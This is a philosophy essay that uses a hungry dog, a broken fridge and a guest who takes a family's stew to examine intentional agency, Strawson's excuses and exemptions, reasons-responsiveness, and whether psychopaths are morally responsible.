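The dog seems to satisfy all of them, but the thermostat may seem to as well. Its sensor responds to the temperature, its dial is set to a target, and it operates the compressor according to the difference between the two. To exclude the thermostat, we need to know when a state counts as a belief or a desire.

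List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers this by changing how we use Dennett's test. For Dennett, all it takes to be an intentional system is that much of the thing's behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He treats success from the intentional stance as evidence of agency, in the way that a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself. List would attribute agency only if it explains the behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do, and for the thermostat it doesn't.

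On List's account, free will requires two further things. One is that the agent has *alternative possibilities*, meaning more than one course of action it could take. He argues that any explanation of a choice already assumes this, because it describes an agent comparing several options in the light of its goals and taking one. Dennett sometimes denies that free will needs alternatives, and cites Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett thinks Luther acted freely although he couldn't have done otherwise. List replies that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values.

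The other requirement is *causal control*, which means that what the agent does depends on its beliefs, desires and intentions. The guest wouldn't have taken the stew if he hadn't intended to, and he would take it in other similar circumstances if he had the same intention. A guest who carried the dish off while sleepwalking would lack this control.

List argues that whether a dog has real alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. "A hungry dog in an empty kitchen with stew on the counter" fits a vast number of exact physical states of the dog's brain and surroundings. Some of them may lead to a jump and others to a nap, so both remain possible at that level even if physics allows only one outcome from each exact state. Opponents will object that the dog is always in one exact state, which settles what it will do, and that we have found alternatives only by leaving out detail.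 List thinks the less detailed level is the right one because explanations of action work only there. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks freedom requires a gap in the physical laws, but that objection applies to people as much as to dogs, so it doesn't help us distinguish the dog from the guest.

### Is the test too easy to pass?

Dennett himself raises an awkward case. We could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that we already knew it wouldn't move and invented the belief and desire to fit.

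Dennett is more willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats. He doubts that a thermostat has any concept of heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, but he places it at the bottom of a scale that continues up to human beings. We could give it eyes to notice people shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As it gains more connections to the world, its states become more clearly about heat and about the room it heats. Dennett sees no point on this scale where real belief suddenly begins.

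The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this makes belief relative to the observer. Martians with a complete grasp of physics could predict everything we do from the physical stance, so to them we would be like thermostats. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but fail to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

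This is a good reply, but it also suggests that Dennett's own standard is too loose. He reports an electrician's explanation that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious path. The advice works, yet lightning has no wants. Complexity is not enough either. List says that we may treat a system as an agent if it is so complex that we can't explain it any other way in practice, but nobody can predict a thunderstorm molecule by molecule, and a storm has no goals. Bennett's condition handles both cases better. Charge and resistance already give a unified explanation of what lightning does in different places, but we have to mention the stew to give one for the dog's various ways of reaching it. Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree, but he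 thinks that some things, including thermostats, don't qualify at all.

### Whose goals are they?

John Searle objected on different grounds to the claim that thermostats have beliefs. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought or a sentence is about something, which is not the same as doing something on purpose. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. A shopper's thought about eggs is about eggs whether or not anyone interprets it, so its intentionality is *original*. On this view, the "4" on the fridge's dial refers to a temperature only because people made the dial and read it, and any goal belongs to whoever wants cold milk. Coeckelbergh similarly says that a speed bump has no intention of its own, although somebody wanted drivers to slow down.

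Dennett replies that our own intentionality is derived too, because our goals come from what natural selection designed us to do, just as a machine's come from what people want it for. Bennett objects that people attributed thoughts and wants to one another for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. Dennett could answer, as Millikan does about Harvey and the heart, that people can recognise beliefs without knowing what makes them beliefs. Bennett's stronger point is that an animal's beliefs and wants depend on how it responds, and would respond, to its surroundings, however it came to be that way.

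A sheepdog illustrates this. It wants to get the sheep into the pen because a shepherd trained it to, but if he walked off in the middle of the job, the dog might well carry on trying. A shopping list would mean nothing if nobody could read it. So a goal can come from someone else and still belong to the animal that has it. Searle himself thought that dogs have original intentionality, so his distinction doesn't change the verdict on the fridge or the dog. It would matter for a machine that pursued its goals as flexibly as a dog does. Searle would want to know whether there was a mind behind the behaviour, while List's conditions don't require consciousness. (Whether any AI system meets those conditions is a separate question.)

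### Beliefs without language

Davidson's claim that thought requires language more directly challenges the idea that a dog can act intentionally. In the first of his two main arguments, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, thinking that the cat is there. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight. Nothing the dog does seems to settle whether it believes that the cat is in the oak or in the oldest tree, and Davidson doubted that it could have either belief without many others about trees and cats. His second argument is that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. He thought that only creatures who talk to one another could have the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what they think.

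Dennett's remarks about language offer a reply to the first argument. Speech gives people more specific thoughts than they would otherwise have, since only someone with words could want a two-egg mushroom omelette and a lightly chilled white Burgundy. Dennett thinks these are special cases, so they don't show that every belief resembles a sentence in the head. Bennett agrees that there may be no fact about which of two similar things an animal believes, but it doesn't follow that the animal believes nothing. We may be unable to say whether the dog thinks of the stew as beef or just as food, yet still know that it thinks there is something to eat on the counter.

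Bennett also shows how behaviour could be evidence of a surprisingly sophisticated intention. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is nearby. It may want the others to believe there is a leopard, or only want them to climb a tree. If the others respond in various ways that all suit the presence of a leopard, and the monkey calls whenever any of these responses would be useful, we have some reason to think it wants them to believe there is a leopard.

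Having a mistaken belief seems different from knowing that beliefs can be mistaken. A dog that goes to the counter, finds nothing and starts searching elsewhere has dealt with a mistake, even if it can't think about its own beliefs. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, which is all the dog needs for minimal agency, though Davidson could say that this isn't belief in his sense. His demand that a believer have the idea of falsehood may matter more when we ask whether a creature can reflect on its reasons and judge them to be bad.

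### Why intention isn't enough for blame

Altehenger and Menges observe that toddlers, people with severe cognitive disabilities, psychopaths and many animals seem to be intentional agents in List's minimal sense. They consider it an open question whether any of these beings can deserve blame. They are relying on intuition, but other debates also separate acting intentionally from deserving blame. Derk Pereboom, for example, denies that anyone deserves blame in the most basic sense, because luck or determinism rules it out, but he doesn't deny that people act intentionally.

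Something can act intentionally, have alternative possibilities and have causal control over its actions without being morally responsible for them. List thinks great apes plausibly have free will as he defines it, but he holds that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which he believes non-human animals largely lack. People can also deserve blame for things they never intended, as when a guest carelessly leaves the fridge door open all night.

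The five-year-old who tipped the stew into the bin could pass Anscombe's test in her own words. If we asked her why she did it, she might say, "So nobody could have any." We would then know that she acted intentionally, but we would still have to find out how well she understood that she shouldn't have done it.

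## Telling an excuse from an exemption

Suppose the host is angry about the stew and somebody defends the culprit. "He thought it was his own dish," said of a guest, and "She's only five," said of a child, are both reasons to stop being angry. But the host can still expect the guest to respect other people's dinners, while he has to ask how much he could expect of the child in the first place.

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, explains this difference by asking what people resent. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. The family is just as hungry whether the guest took the stew by mistake or because he didn't care about them. Their resentment depends on the quality of his will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference his act shows.

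Resentment is one of what Strawson calls the reactive attitudes, as is gratitude, which responds to goodwill. A second guest may feel indignant on the family's behalf, and the one who took the stew may feel guilty. These feelings all involve a demand that people show each other reasonable regard. Strawson goes further and says that to make this demand is the same thing as to be prone to such feelings.

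### Two kinds of plea

An excuse, as philosophers now use the term, shows that a person met the demand after all. For example, he didn't know, somebody pushed him, or his action was the only way to prevent something worse.

Exemptions change how we see the person, for example as a child or as someone who has lost touch with reality. We then tend to take the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson says that we can fight someone we see this way but can't quarrel with him, and can talk to him but only pretend to reason with him. We may still fear, pity or even love him.

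We can also take the objective attitude towards an ordinary adult for a while, perhaps because dealing with him exhausts us. A host whose guest has stolen three dinners may stop arguing and put a lock on the kitchen door. This doesn't exempt the guest, who is as much to blame as before.

Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, thinks "exemption" is a misleading and sometimes dangerous label. She prefers to say that the quality of the person's will no longer "matters", in the limited sense that we don't respond to it with resentment or gratitude. It can still matter in other ways. For example, a delirious man's hostility may be frightening, and his nurse has to take it into account.

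### A test, and six sentences about dinner

To tell whether a plea is an excuse or an exemption, we can assume it is true and imagine that someone then tells the culprit whose dinner it is and removes any outside pressure. A minute later, the culprit does the same thing again. The plea was an excuse if we could now resent the act, and an exemption if we still couldn't.

| Plea | Could we resent it the second time? | Verdict |
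|---|---|---|
| "He thought it was the dish he had brought." | Yes | Excuse |
| "Somebody bumped into him and he dropped it." | Yes | Excuse |
| "He was delirious with fever." | Not until he recovers | Temporary exemption |
| "She's only five." | Only in part | Partial exemption, which she will outgrow |
| "He forgot to shut the fridge door." | Yes | Excuse only if he took enough care |
| "The fridge malfunctioned." | The question makes no sense | Neither |

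"He's been under terrible strain" is harder to classify. Strawson groups it with the exemptions, because the man wasn't himself, but he adds that we may still resent the act, only less. If the guest carries on after being told whose dinner it is, the strain will probably excuse very little.

The test doesn't work for a fridge because a fridge can't understand whose dinner it is spoiling. An excuse shows that apparent disregard wasn't real, but a warm fridge never appeared to disregard anyone. An exemption removes someone from the class of those we can blame, and the fridge was never in it. Hieronymi observes that a flat tyre may frustrate us, but if we resent it, we recognise that as a mistake. We do sometimes "blame" a faulty compass for an accident, but *Accountability (II)* (Bennett, 2008) describes this as a weaker sense of the word that carries no reproach.

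"The fridge malfunctioned" can excuse a person. A host who has to serve sandwiches may say it to his guests, and it clears him if he had no warning. If he ignored a grinding noise from the fridge all week, they may think he should have done something about it.

### Harm that nobody intended

Even when "I didn't mean to" is true, it is often not enough to excuse someone. The guest who carelessly left the fridge door open didn't intend to spoil the stew, but we also resent indifference, so we can blame him if he didn't care enough to check the door. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who knocks into you while recklessly pushing past to see somebody else. You will probably resent this less than a deliberate shove, but you are unlikely to forgive it completely.

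A reckless person notices a risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. Negligence is harder to explain because the negligent guest never decided to endanger the stew. Suppose he is fond of the family and normally careful, and forgot the door only this once. It seems unfair to call him indifferent, but he would still owe them an apology.

We can explain this by asking what the guest was able to do as well as what he intended. He knew that fridge doors need shutting, nothing stopped him from checking, and he could have remembered. A guest with severe memory loss may be just as fond of the family and leave the door open in the same way, but we wouldn't blame him, because nobody could have relied on him to remember. A guest who clicked the door shut before a worn latch gave way took reasonable care, so he has an excuse. We therefore blame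 people for negligence when they could have taken the care that others could fairly expect, but didn't.

Strawson's later writings make negligence look like more of a problem. In 1995 he listed conditions for acting responsibly, one of which is that the agent knew what he was doing (quoted in De Mesel 2022, *Taking the Straight Path*). The forgetful guest didn't know he was leaving the door open. But Strawson says only that the agent "ideally" has this knowledge, which leaves room for blaming someone who could easily have had it.

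### Could everyone have an exemption?

The fridge broke because of earlier physical events, and perhaps everything the guest does has causes of the same sort. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Some philosophers conclude that if determinism is true, nobody is to blame for anything. Strawson gave his lecture mainly to answer them.

Strawson argues that determinism wouldn't give everyone an excuse, because it doesn't imply that everybody who does harm is ignorant or has no choice but to do it. It wouldn't give everyone an exemption either, because exemptions are for people who are abnormal or immature, and it is contradictory to say that everybody is abnormal. He also doubts that any theory could make people stop feeling resentment and gratitude toward each other. If we could choose whether to stop, he thinks we should decide by what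 human life would gain or lose, which doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that this argument confuses being abnormal with being incapable. A delirious man is exempt because of what he can't do, not because delirium is rare. If an epidemic made everyone delirious, delirium would be normal, but people would still be just as hard to reason with.

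Hieronymi defends the argument by asking us to imagine people who naturally have only as much memory and self-control as we have when fairly drunk. They would expect less of each other rather than spend their lives exempting each other, and outbursts that we find insulting would be an unremarkable part of life. She concludes that if everyone has the same limitation, people adjust their demands to it. This is plausible for drunkenness, since drunk people can still understand some demands, but less plausible for the epidemic, because a delirious population may not understand even the most modest demand.

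The Indian philosopher Rajendra Prasad raised a different objection, that determinism might be a reason in its own right to stop blaming people, even if it provides none of the familiar excuses and exemptions. Strawson could rule this out only by assuming that nothing but the familiar pleas can remove blame, which is what he was trying to prove. De Mesel reports that Strawson fully accepted the criticism.

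Strawson replaced the failed argument with a list of conditions. Besides knowing what he is doing, the agent must be free from overwhelming compulsion, have the resources and opportunity to act differently, be aware of other possibilities, and choose in light of his own beliefs and attitudes. Strawson thinks that when we say someone could have acted otherwise, we mean only that certain kinds of obstacles were absent. If we criticise a man for not helping and his friend replies that helping isn't in his nature, we are more likely to think worse of the man than to withdraw the criticism.

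### Does blaming people make them responsible?

On one view, whether the guest is responsible depends on facts about him, and resentment is appropriate when it responds to those facts. On the response-dependent view, which David Shoemaker defends, whether he is responsible depends on whether resentment is a fitting response to him. This second view has trouble with ordinary explanations. If we ask why nobody resents the guest, "He didn't know it was theirs" seems to explain why he isn't responsible, and we can understand it without mentioning anyone's feelings.

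De Mesel thinks that Strawson was answering two questions. One is what someone has to be like to be responsible, and he answers it in the 1995 list without mentioning resentment. The other is why human beings have a concept of responsibility at all, and his answer is that we care how other people regard us. On this reading, the host's anger can't make the guest responsible, but people who never minded each other's contempt might not have needed the concept.

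Bennett compares Strawson's view with that of Moritz Schlick, who thought we should hold people accountable when blame can improve their behaviour. Bennett thinks Schlick draws the line in about the right place but for the wrong reason. An angry host isn't usually trying to improve the guest, and someone who only wanted to improve him could do it cheerfully. Schlick's approach would also seem to require us to replace gratitude with attempts to encourage more favours. On Bennett's reading, resentment is out of place when someone is incapable of ordinary adult relationships, or when an act doesn't show the attitude it seems to show. Even when resentment is appropriate, it isn't compulsory, so one host may be furious about the stew while another shrugs, and neither need be mistaken.

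McGeer (2014), in *P. F. Strawson’s Consequentialism*, gives more weight to the effects of blame. Resentment is a response to what the guest did, but she thinks the practice is justified partly because it regulates how people behave. It does this by expressing a demand, not by treating people as objects to manipulate. A demand makes sense only when we address it to someone who can understand it and live up to it.

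On Hieronymi's reading, our practice settles more than it does on the others. She takes literally the claim that to make the demand is to be prone to react, so a society's standards consist in its members' readiness to feel resentment and gratitude. On her view, if nobody minded when guests took leftovers home, taking them would no longer be disrespectful.

Russell replies that a practice can't justify itself in this way. It may be human nature to be prone to resentment, but it doesn't follow that any particular case of resentment is justified. Suppose we discovered that somebody was secretly controlling everyone's choices. We would still be prone to resentment, but we would have reason to think each instance of it was mistaken. So he thinks that Strawson's theory needs a much fuller account of the capacities that make people responsible. (Philosophers have proposed several.)

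### Could we start blaming fridges?

If practice settles who is responsible, it may seem that we could extend the practice to anything. Imagine a town where people scold their fridges, demand apologies from them and teach their children to do the same. After fifty years, everyone there sincerely resents a fridge that breaks down.

The fridges still wouldn't be responsible. Resentment responds to ill will or indifference, and a fridge has neither. For Bennett, resenting a fridge would be as misplaced as fear where there is no danger. On McGeer's account, the townspeople are making a demand that no fridge can understand. Hieronymi can agree, because she also holds that reactive attitudes respond to the will an act shows, not just to behaviour.

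The practice can still settle how much ability is enough and how much regard people owe each other. A school decides how fast a child has to run to join the team, though that doesn't change how fast she runs. In one town it may be rude to keep a borrowed dish for a week, and in another nobody minds.

Letting practice settle how much regard is due carries a more serious danger. A society might stop resenting the way it treats its servants, and on Hieronymi's account its members would then seem to show no disrespect. She answers that we can criticise a whole society's standards by appealing to ideals such as equality, even if we can't prove our ideals correct. Her critics may say that people with terrible ideals could criticise us in the same way. She accepts that we might be wrong, but doesn't think an account of morality has to rule this out.

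### Giving up resentment altogether

In *The Objective Attitude*, Sommers (2007) argues that we could take the objective attitude towards everyone and live well. He imagines Sally, who believes that nobody deserves praise or blame because nobody is ultimately the source of their own character. If a thief empties her house, she may be furious and want him locked up to prevent more thefts, but she thinks it makes no more sense to resent him than to resent a tree that falls on the roof. She can also warmly thank a stranger who returns her lost wallet and be glad that such people exist.

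The philosopher Susan Wolf fears that in a world like this we would choose our friends as we choose furniture. Sommers replies that people love their dogs, and believe their dogs love them, even though they know that breeding and regular meals produced the affection. He thinks love between adults is deeper because humans are more complicated, and he doesn't think it depends on anyone deserving praise. He admits that Sally will still feel flashes of resentment, but expects them to fade if she doesn't indulge them.

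Russell is probably right that Strawson made the objective attitude sound too bleak. He also notes that love and friendship may not be reactive attitudes at all, in which case we could keep them without resentment. But the tree had no attitude towards Sally, while the thief knew the things were hers and took them anyway. If resentment is a response to that attitude, determinism gives Sally no reason to stop resenting him, because he still had contempt for her, whatever caused it.

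Sommers can accept that the thief showed contempt and still deny that he deserves blame for it. He and Strawson disagree about what we assume when we resent someone. Sommers thinks we assume that the thief deserves blame in a sense that nobody can, given how people come to be who they are. Strawson thinks we assume only that the thief could have shown regard for Sally and didn't, and he doubts that anyone can explain what ultimate responsibility would be.

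Sally would also still have to treat people differently from fridges. Sommers grants that people deliberate and sometimes respond to reasons, and he finds little argument for Strawson's claim that we can only pretend to reason with someone we see objectively. If a guest took her stew, Sally wouldn't resent him, but she could still ask him not to do it again and tell him why.

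## Deciding whether something can have obligations

Sally could sensibly ask the guest to leave her stew alone because he could understand the request and act on it. Philosophers sum up this condition as "ought implies can", which they usually trace to Kant. It means that someone is obligated to do something only if he can do it, so the snowed-in guest has no duty to bring the dish back tonight. He still has other duties, but something that could never meet any demand would have none.

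Not everything we call inability removes an obligation. Someone who says "I can't face giving it back" usually can give it back. A man who gambles away borrowed money really can't repay it on Friday, yet his creditor will say that he ought to. Defenders of the principle "ought implies can" could reply that he broke his obligation when he gambled, while he was still able to keep it. This reply applies only to someone who once had the ability, so it doesn't imply that a fridge has obligations.

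A trained dog is a harder case because it *can* stay off the counter. It would also pass Schlick's test for accountability, since a scolding can improve its behaviour. *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"* reports the standard objection that children and animals respond to rewards and punishments too, yet we don't regard them as responsible. For the slogan to explain why the dog has no duty to leave the stew, "can" has to mean more than being able to make the right movements. The dog would have to be able to leave the stew because it is somebody else's dinner. A demand gives its target a reason, and it is inappropriate if the target couldn't understand that reason or act on it. Philosophers disagree about which capacity this requires.

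### Stepping back from a desire

Kant thought animals act on inclination, while a rational being can ask whether everyone could act on the principle it is about to follow. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard built on this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A hungry guest, for example, can notice that he wants the stew and ask whether wanting it is a good enough reason to take it. Korsgaard calls this reflective endorsement, and she thinks obligations come from it. If the guest can't endorse taking the stew and still be the person he thinks he is, he has an obligation to leave it. An animal that can't step back from its desires can't ask this question, so on her view it has no obligations.

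Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, called a creature that doesn't step back a "wanton". A wanton may be clever about satisfying its desires, but it doesn't care which of them it acts on. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children are wantons. Other people have desires about their desires. For example, a reluctant addict wants not to act on his craving (Williams 2017, *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*).

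Williams thinks this leaves out something important. A man may wish he didn't want to spite his former lover, but he is still responsible if he acts on that desire. Williams also repeats Gary Watson's objection that people deciding what to do usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Korsgaard's theory avoids this objection because the guest in her example asks whether he has a good reason.

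Both theories have trouble with JoJo, a character invented by Susan Wolf and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. He is the son of an evil dictator and grows up to be just as sadistic. He imprisons and tortures his subjects, and he is happy to be the sort of person who does. He isn't a wanton, because he has exactly the desires he wants to have. But Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

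Korsgaard could answer that if JoJo reflected far enough, he would find that other people's humanity matters as much as his own. But we would then need to know whether he could reflect that far. So the ability to step back may be necessary for having obligations, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

R. Jay Wallace proposes a capacity that JoJo may lack, reflective self-control, which is the ability to grasp moral reasons and govern one's behaviour by them. Wallace argues that because blame is unpleasant to receive, it seems unfair to blame someone for breaching a standard he couldn't understand or couldn't follow.

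John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential account of this type in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a responsible person acts from a process that is responsive to reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, separates the two abilities this involves:

- **Receptivity** is the ability to recognise that something counts for or against an action.
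- **Reactivity** is the ability to control what one does in the light of those reasons.

Recognizing a reason to act differently and being able to act on it are separate abilities. Someone with a severe compulsion may see every reason to stop but be unable to, while someone with excellent self-control may see no reason to use it.

Fischer and Ravizza settle on *moderate* reasons-responsiveness as a requirement for responsibility. If a person always had to act on a sufficient reason, nobody who gave in to temptation would be responsible. Requiring only that he would act on some reason is too lenient, because a guest who would have spared the stew only if the dish had been blue would then qualify. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. If he thinks one reason is good enough, he should see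 that a stronger one is good enough too. They set a weaker requirement for reactivity, which is acting on the reasons he recognises. If he would act on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise, they think he has the ability to act on others.

To apply this to the guest who took the family's dinner, we imagine changing the circumstances one at a time and ask what he would have done. Suppose these are the answers.

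| What is different | What he would have done | Receptive? | Reactive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stew smells sour. | Left it, to avoid being ill | Yes | Yes |
| The host is watching him. | Left it, to avoid a scene | Yes | Yes |
| He learns that the five-year-old has had no lunch and there is no other food in the house. | Left it for her | Yes, to a moral reason | Yes |
| The host has asked him to leave it for the family. | Admitted to himself that he should leave it, and taken it | Yes, to a moral reason | No |
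| The stew belongs to a neighbour who once insulted him. | Taken it, seeing nothing wrong with that | No | Not tested |

He recognises a sufficient reason to leave the stew in four of the five cases and acts on it in three. Two of the four reasons are moral. The pattern makes sense, since a child's hunger moves him more than a polite request does. He gives in to temptation when the host has asked him to leave the stew, but the other cases suggest that he could have resisted. His failure to recognise the reason involving the neighbour is a gap in his receptivity, and most people have a few such gaps. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he is responsible for taking the family's dinner.

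Different answers would exempt him. If he would have taken the stew in all five cases, even while he could smell that it was bad and was begging somebody to stop him, he would be receptive without being reactive. If his answers followed no pattern, so that a slightly hungry child would stop him but a starving one wouldn't, we would doubt that he understood how reasons work. If he would leave the stew when it was sour or the host was watching, but see no reason to in the other three cases, he would respond well to reasons that concern himself but not at all to moral ones, and on this account he would be exempt too.

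We can't observe what someone would have done, so the host has to infer it from how the guest behaves at other times. Frankfurt's work also raised a technical problem. Suppose an enemy of the family can control the guest's thoughts, and will make him take the stew if he shows any sign of leaving it. The guest takes it unprompted, so the enemy does nothing. The guest would have taken the stew whatever reasons he had, yet he seems just as much to blame as before. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the process that actually led to the act, here the guest's ordinary thinking, and ask what it would have led to if nobody had interfered. They add that the process must be the person's own, which depends partly on his history. Some philosophers, including David Brink, Dana Nelkin and Michael McKenna, prefer to ask about the person's abilities rather than a process inside him.

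Critics have also questioned the lower standard for reactivity. Suppose a guest with a compulsion to take food would put the dish down only if the kitchen caught fire. He would act on one good reason, but that hardly shows that he could act on a hungry child's need. It seems better to require a sensible pattern both in the reasons a person would recognise and in those he would act on.

### Answering other people

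Someone could exercise reasons-responsiveness alone. Another group of philosophers thinks obligations are essentially something people hold each other to, so anyone who has them must be able to take part in that practice. Watson argues that resentment is already a kind of communication. Someone who resents the guest is on the way to telling him, "You can't treat us like that." Like McGeer, Watson thinks the guest must be able to understand the demand, and because the demand is moral, the guest needs moral understanding as well as English.

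McKenna compares the practice to a conversation. The guest takes the stew, the host objects, and the guest apologises or defends himself. Someone without moral understanding couldn't reply properly to the objection. McKenna thinks that, if his impairment is severe enough, he couldn't even start the conversation, because his act wouldn't express the kind of attitude the host objects to.

The host could point out that it would be bad for the children to go hungry, which a passing stranger could also say. Or he could say, "That's ours, so leave it." On Stephen Darwall's view, this gives the guest a reason to comply because the host has the authority to make the demand. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, explains that for Darwall the good results of holding someone responsible are the wrong kind of reason for doing so. To have an obligation, on this view, the guest must be able to recognise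 that other people have authority to make demands of him, and to make the same demands of himself.

People make demands of themselves partly by feeling guilty, and Paul Russell treats such feelings as part of moral understanding. A person who fully understands that stealing dinners is wrong can apply the standard to himself and feel bad when he breaks it, and someone who can't do this "does not really get it", as Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, quotes him. (Whether these capacities need consciousness is a question that comes up with AI systems.)

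Guilt is probably too narrow a test. A severely depressed guest may feel nothing when he takes the stew, but still know that he has let the family down and set about replacing it. Concern for other people, or a settled respect for what they are owed, could motivate him as guilt motivates most of us. It is more plausible that a person needs some attitude of this kind to see moral reasons as reasons than that he needs one particular emotion.

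One difficulty for the address theory is that we blame the dead, although nobody can demand anything of them. Its defenders can reply that the dead could have understood the demand when they acted. Robert H. Wallace (not the Wallace who defends reflective self-control) raises another problem, which Watson himself had noticed. People who do extreme evil may have left the moral community so completely that nobody can reason with them, and this could exempt the worst people from blame. To avoid this, we have to distinguish a person who can't understand a demand from one who understands it and enjoys refusing, like a torturer who savours his victims' pleas.

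These theories give the same answer about most people. A guest who can see that the family's need is a reason not to take their dinner, and who can act on that reason, can normally also understand a complaint from the family and feel bad about it. But some people seem able to plan and reason while being indifferent to what they owe others, and the theories give different answers about them.

### The psychopath

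In 1941 the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published a study of patients who were charming and intelligent but kept lying, cheating and getting arrested. One of them, whom he called Frank, could say all the right things about goodness and love, but Cleckley thought the words meant nothing to him. He compared Frank to a colour-blind man who doesn't know there is anything he can't see.

Clinicians now usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist. According to Ramirez, they score each trait from 0 to 2, up to a total of 40. Most people score about 5 or 6, and the diagnostic threshold is between 25 and 30, depending on the country. Most psychopaths aren't murderers. Some have successful careers and stay out of prison, which suggests that they can follow rules when it suits them.

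A psychopathic guest could easily plan how to get the stew. He might also reflect on his desires and be content with them. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* explains why philosophers disagree about such a person. Some hold that he is responsible if he can reason about what to do and govern himself accordingly. Others think he must also be able to grasp distinctly moral reasons.

Researchers have studied whether psychopaths can understand moral obligations. Most people think stealing a wallet would be wrong even if someone in charge allowed it, whereas using the wrong fork at dinner only breaks a custom. Ramirez cites studies in which psychopaths had difficulty telling moral rules from customs. This suggests that they think of harming people as wrong only because a rule forbids it, although other researchers doubt that the distinction captures the whole of morality.

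Psychopaths' statements about right and wrong may be unreliable because many of them lie fluently. So Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators gave prisoners a test that is hard to fake. A word such as "murder" normally prepares people, automatically and in less than a second, to respond negatively to whatever comes next. Prisoners who scored low for psychopathy showed this effect. Among those who scored high, it was much weaker or absent for moral wrongs, but they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them.

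The contrast with other unpleasant words is the strongest part of this evidence, because it counts against the idea that psychopaths simply react less to everything. But a person can understand that something is wrong without reacting to the word for it. A judge who has dealt with fraud for thirty years may no longer react to the word "fraud", but she still knows what is wrong with it. Sinnott-Armstrong also limits his conclusion to core wrongs such as murder and serious assault, so it doesn't tell us much about cases involving leftovers.

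Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, makes a related objection to David Shoemaker's argument that psychopaths are insensitive to moral reasons because they have an emotional deficit. Finlay thinks that "emotional deficit", "insensitive to reasons" and "moral judgement" can each mean more than one thing. He argues that if we keep the meanings fixed throughout, the evidence contradicts the argument, and if we don't, the conclusion doesn't follow.

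### Is contempt enough for blame?

If the evidence is right and the psychopathic guest can't see that the family's need is a reason to leave their dinner, Watson's theory gives us a case for exempting him. The host's complaint is a moral demand, but the guest hears only that the host is annoyed. On Wallace's theory, blaming the guest would also be unfair. Ramirez compares this to resenting a foul-mouthed parrot.

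T. M. Scanlon disagrees. He thinks that whether people can object to an act depends on the judgement about reasons it expresses. The guest knew that the children would go hungry and decided that this was no reason to leave the stew. He therefore treated their interests as worthless, and they can object to that whether or not he was capable of valuing those interests. Matthew Talbert applies this view to a psychopathic mugger. The mugger may have no moral concepts, but he still judges that nothing about his victim counts against robbing her. Some philosophers who share this approach think of blame as a protest, and people can have good reason to protest against somebody who will never listen.

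Shoemaker, Neil Levy and others reply that failing to respect someone isn't always disrespect. If Cleckley's comparison is right, the guest can no more despise the family's claims than a colour-blind man can despise red. But the comparison makes the guest look better than he is. A colour-blind man who learns that he is picking unripe tomatoes can ask a friend to check them. The guest already knows that his act will leave children hungry. He lacks only the thought that their hunger matters, and Scanlon can say that this is exactly what the family objects to.

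Patricia Greenspan adds that we all have blind spots, such as ignoring the needs of people far away, and that these don't release us from blame. This argument is less persuasive. Someone who ignores distant strangers usually cares about people nearby, so he has an ability he could use, but the psychopath may lack that ability.

Scanlon has shown that the guest's act means something to the family that a fridge's failure can't, because it reflects what he thinks about them, but not that the guest could have met their demand. So the psychopath deserves blame if blame is only a judgement about what someone's act expresses. If blame also implies that he should have done better, he is still exempt, because "ought" implies "can". Ramirez takes a middle position. He thinks that resentment is unfair to psychopaths because it holds them to moral standards they don't understand, but that hatred, disgust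 and contempt can be appropriate responses to someone who thinks other people don't matter.

All of this depends on the inability being real, which is hard to establish. Williams gives the example of a committed racist who may seem unable to accept arguments for equality but might still respond to some appeal, perhaps to fairness or compassion. Williams also notes that people with less moral ability will tend to behave worse, so if we reduced blame whenever that ability was low, we would blame least the people we most need to hold responsible.

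Psychopathy comes in degrees, so some psychopaths may be partly to blame for what they do, rather than fully to blame or fully exempt. *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* reports that clinicians and courts tend to prefer this mitigating view, on which psychopaths have impaired moral understanding but are still partly responsible. Philosophers more often favour exemption. Levy mentions a suggestion by the psychologist James Blair that psychopaths can at least understand that the law forbids certain acts, which could support partial responsibility. But that understanding gives the guest a reason to avoid punishment, and he can have that reason without grasping that he owes anybody anything.

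### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

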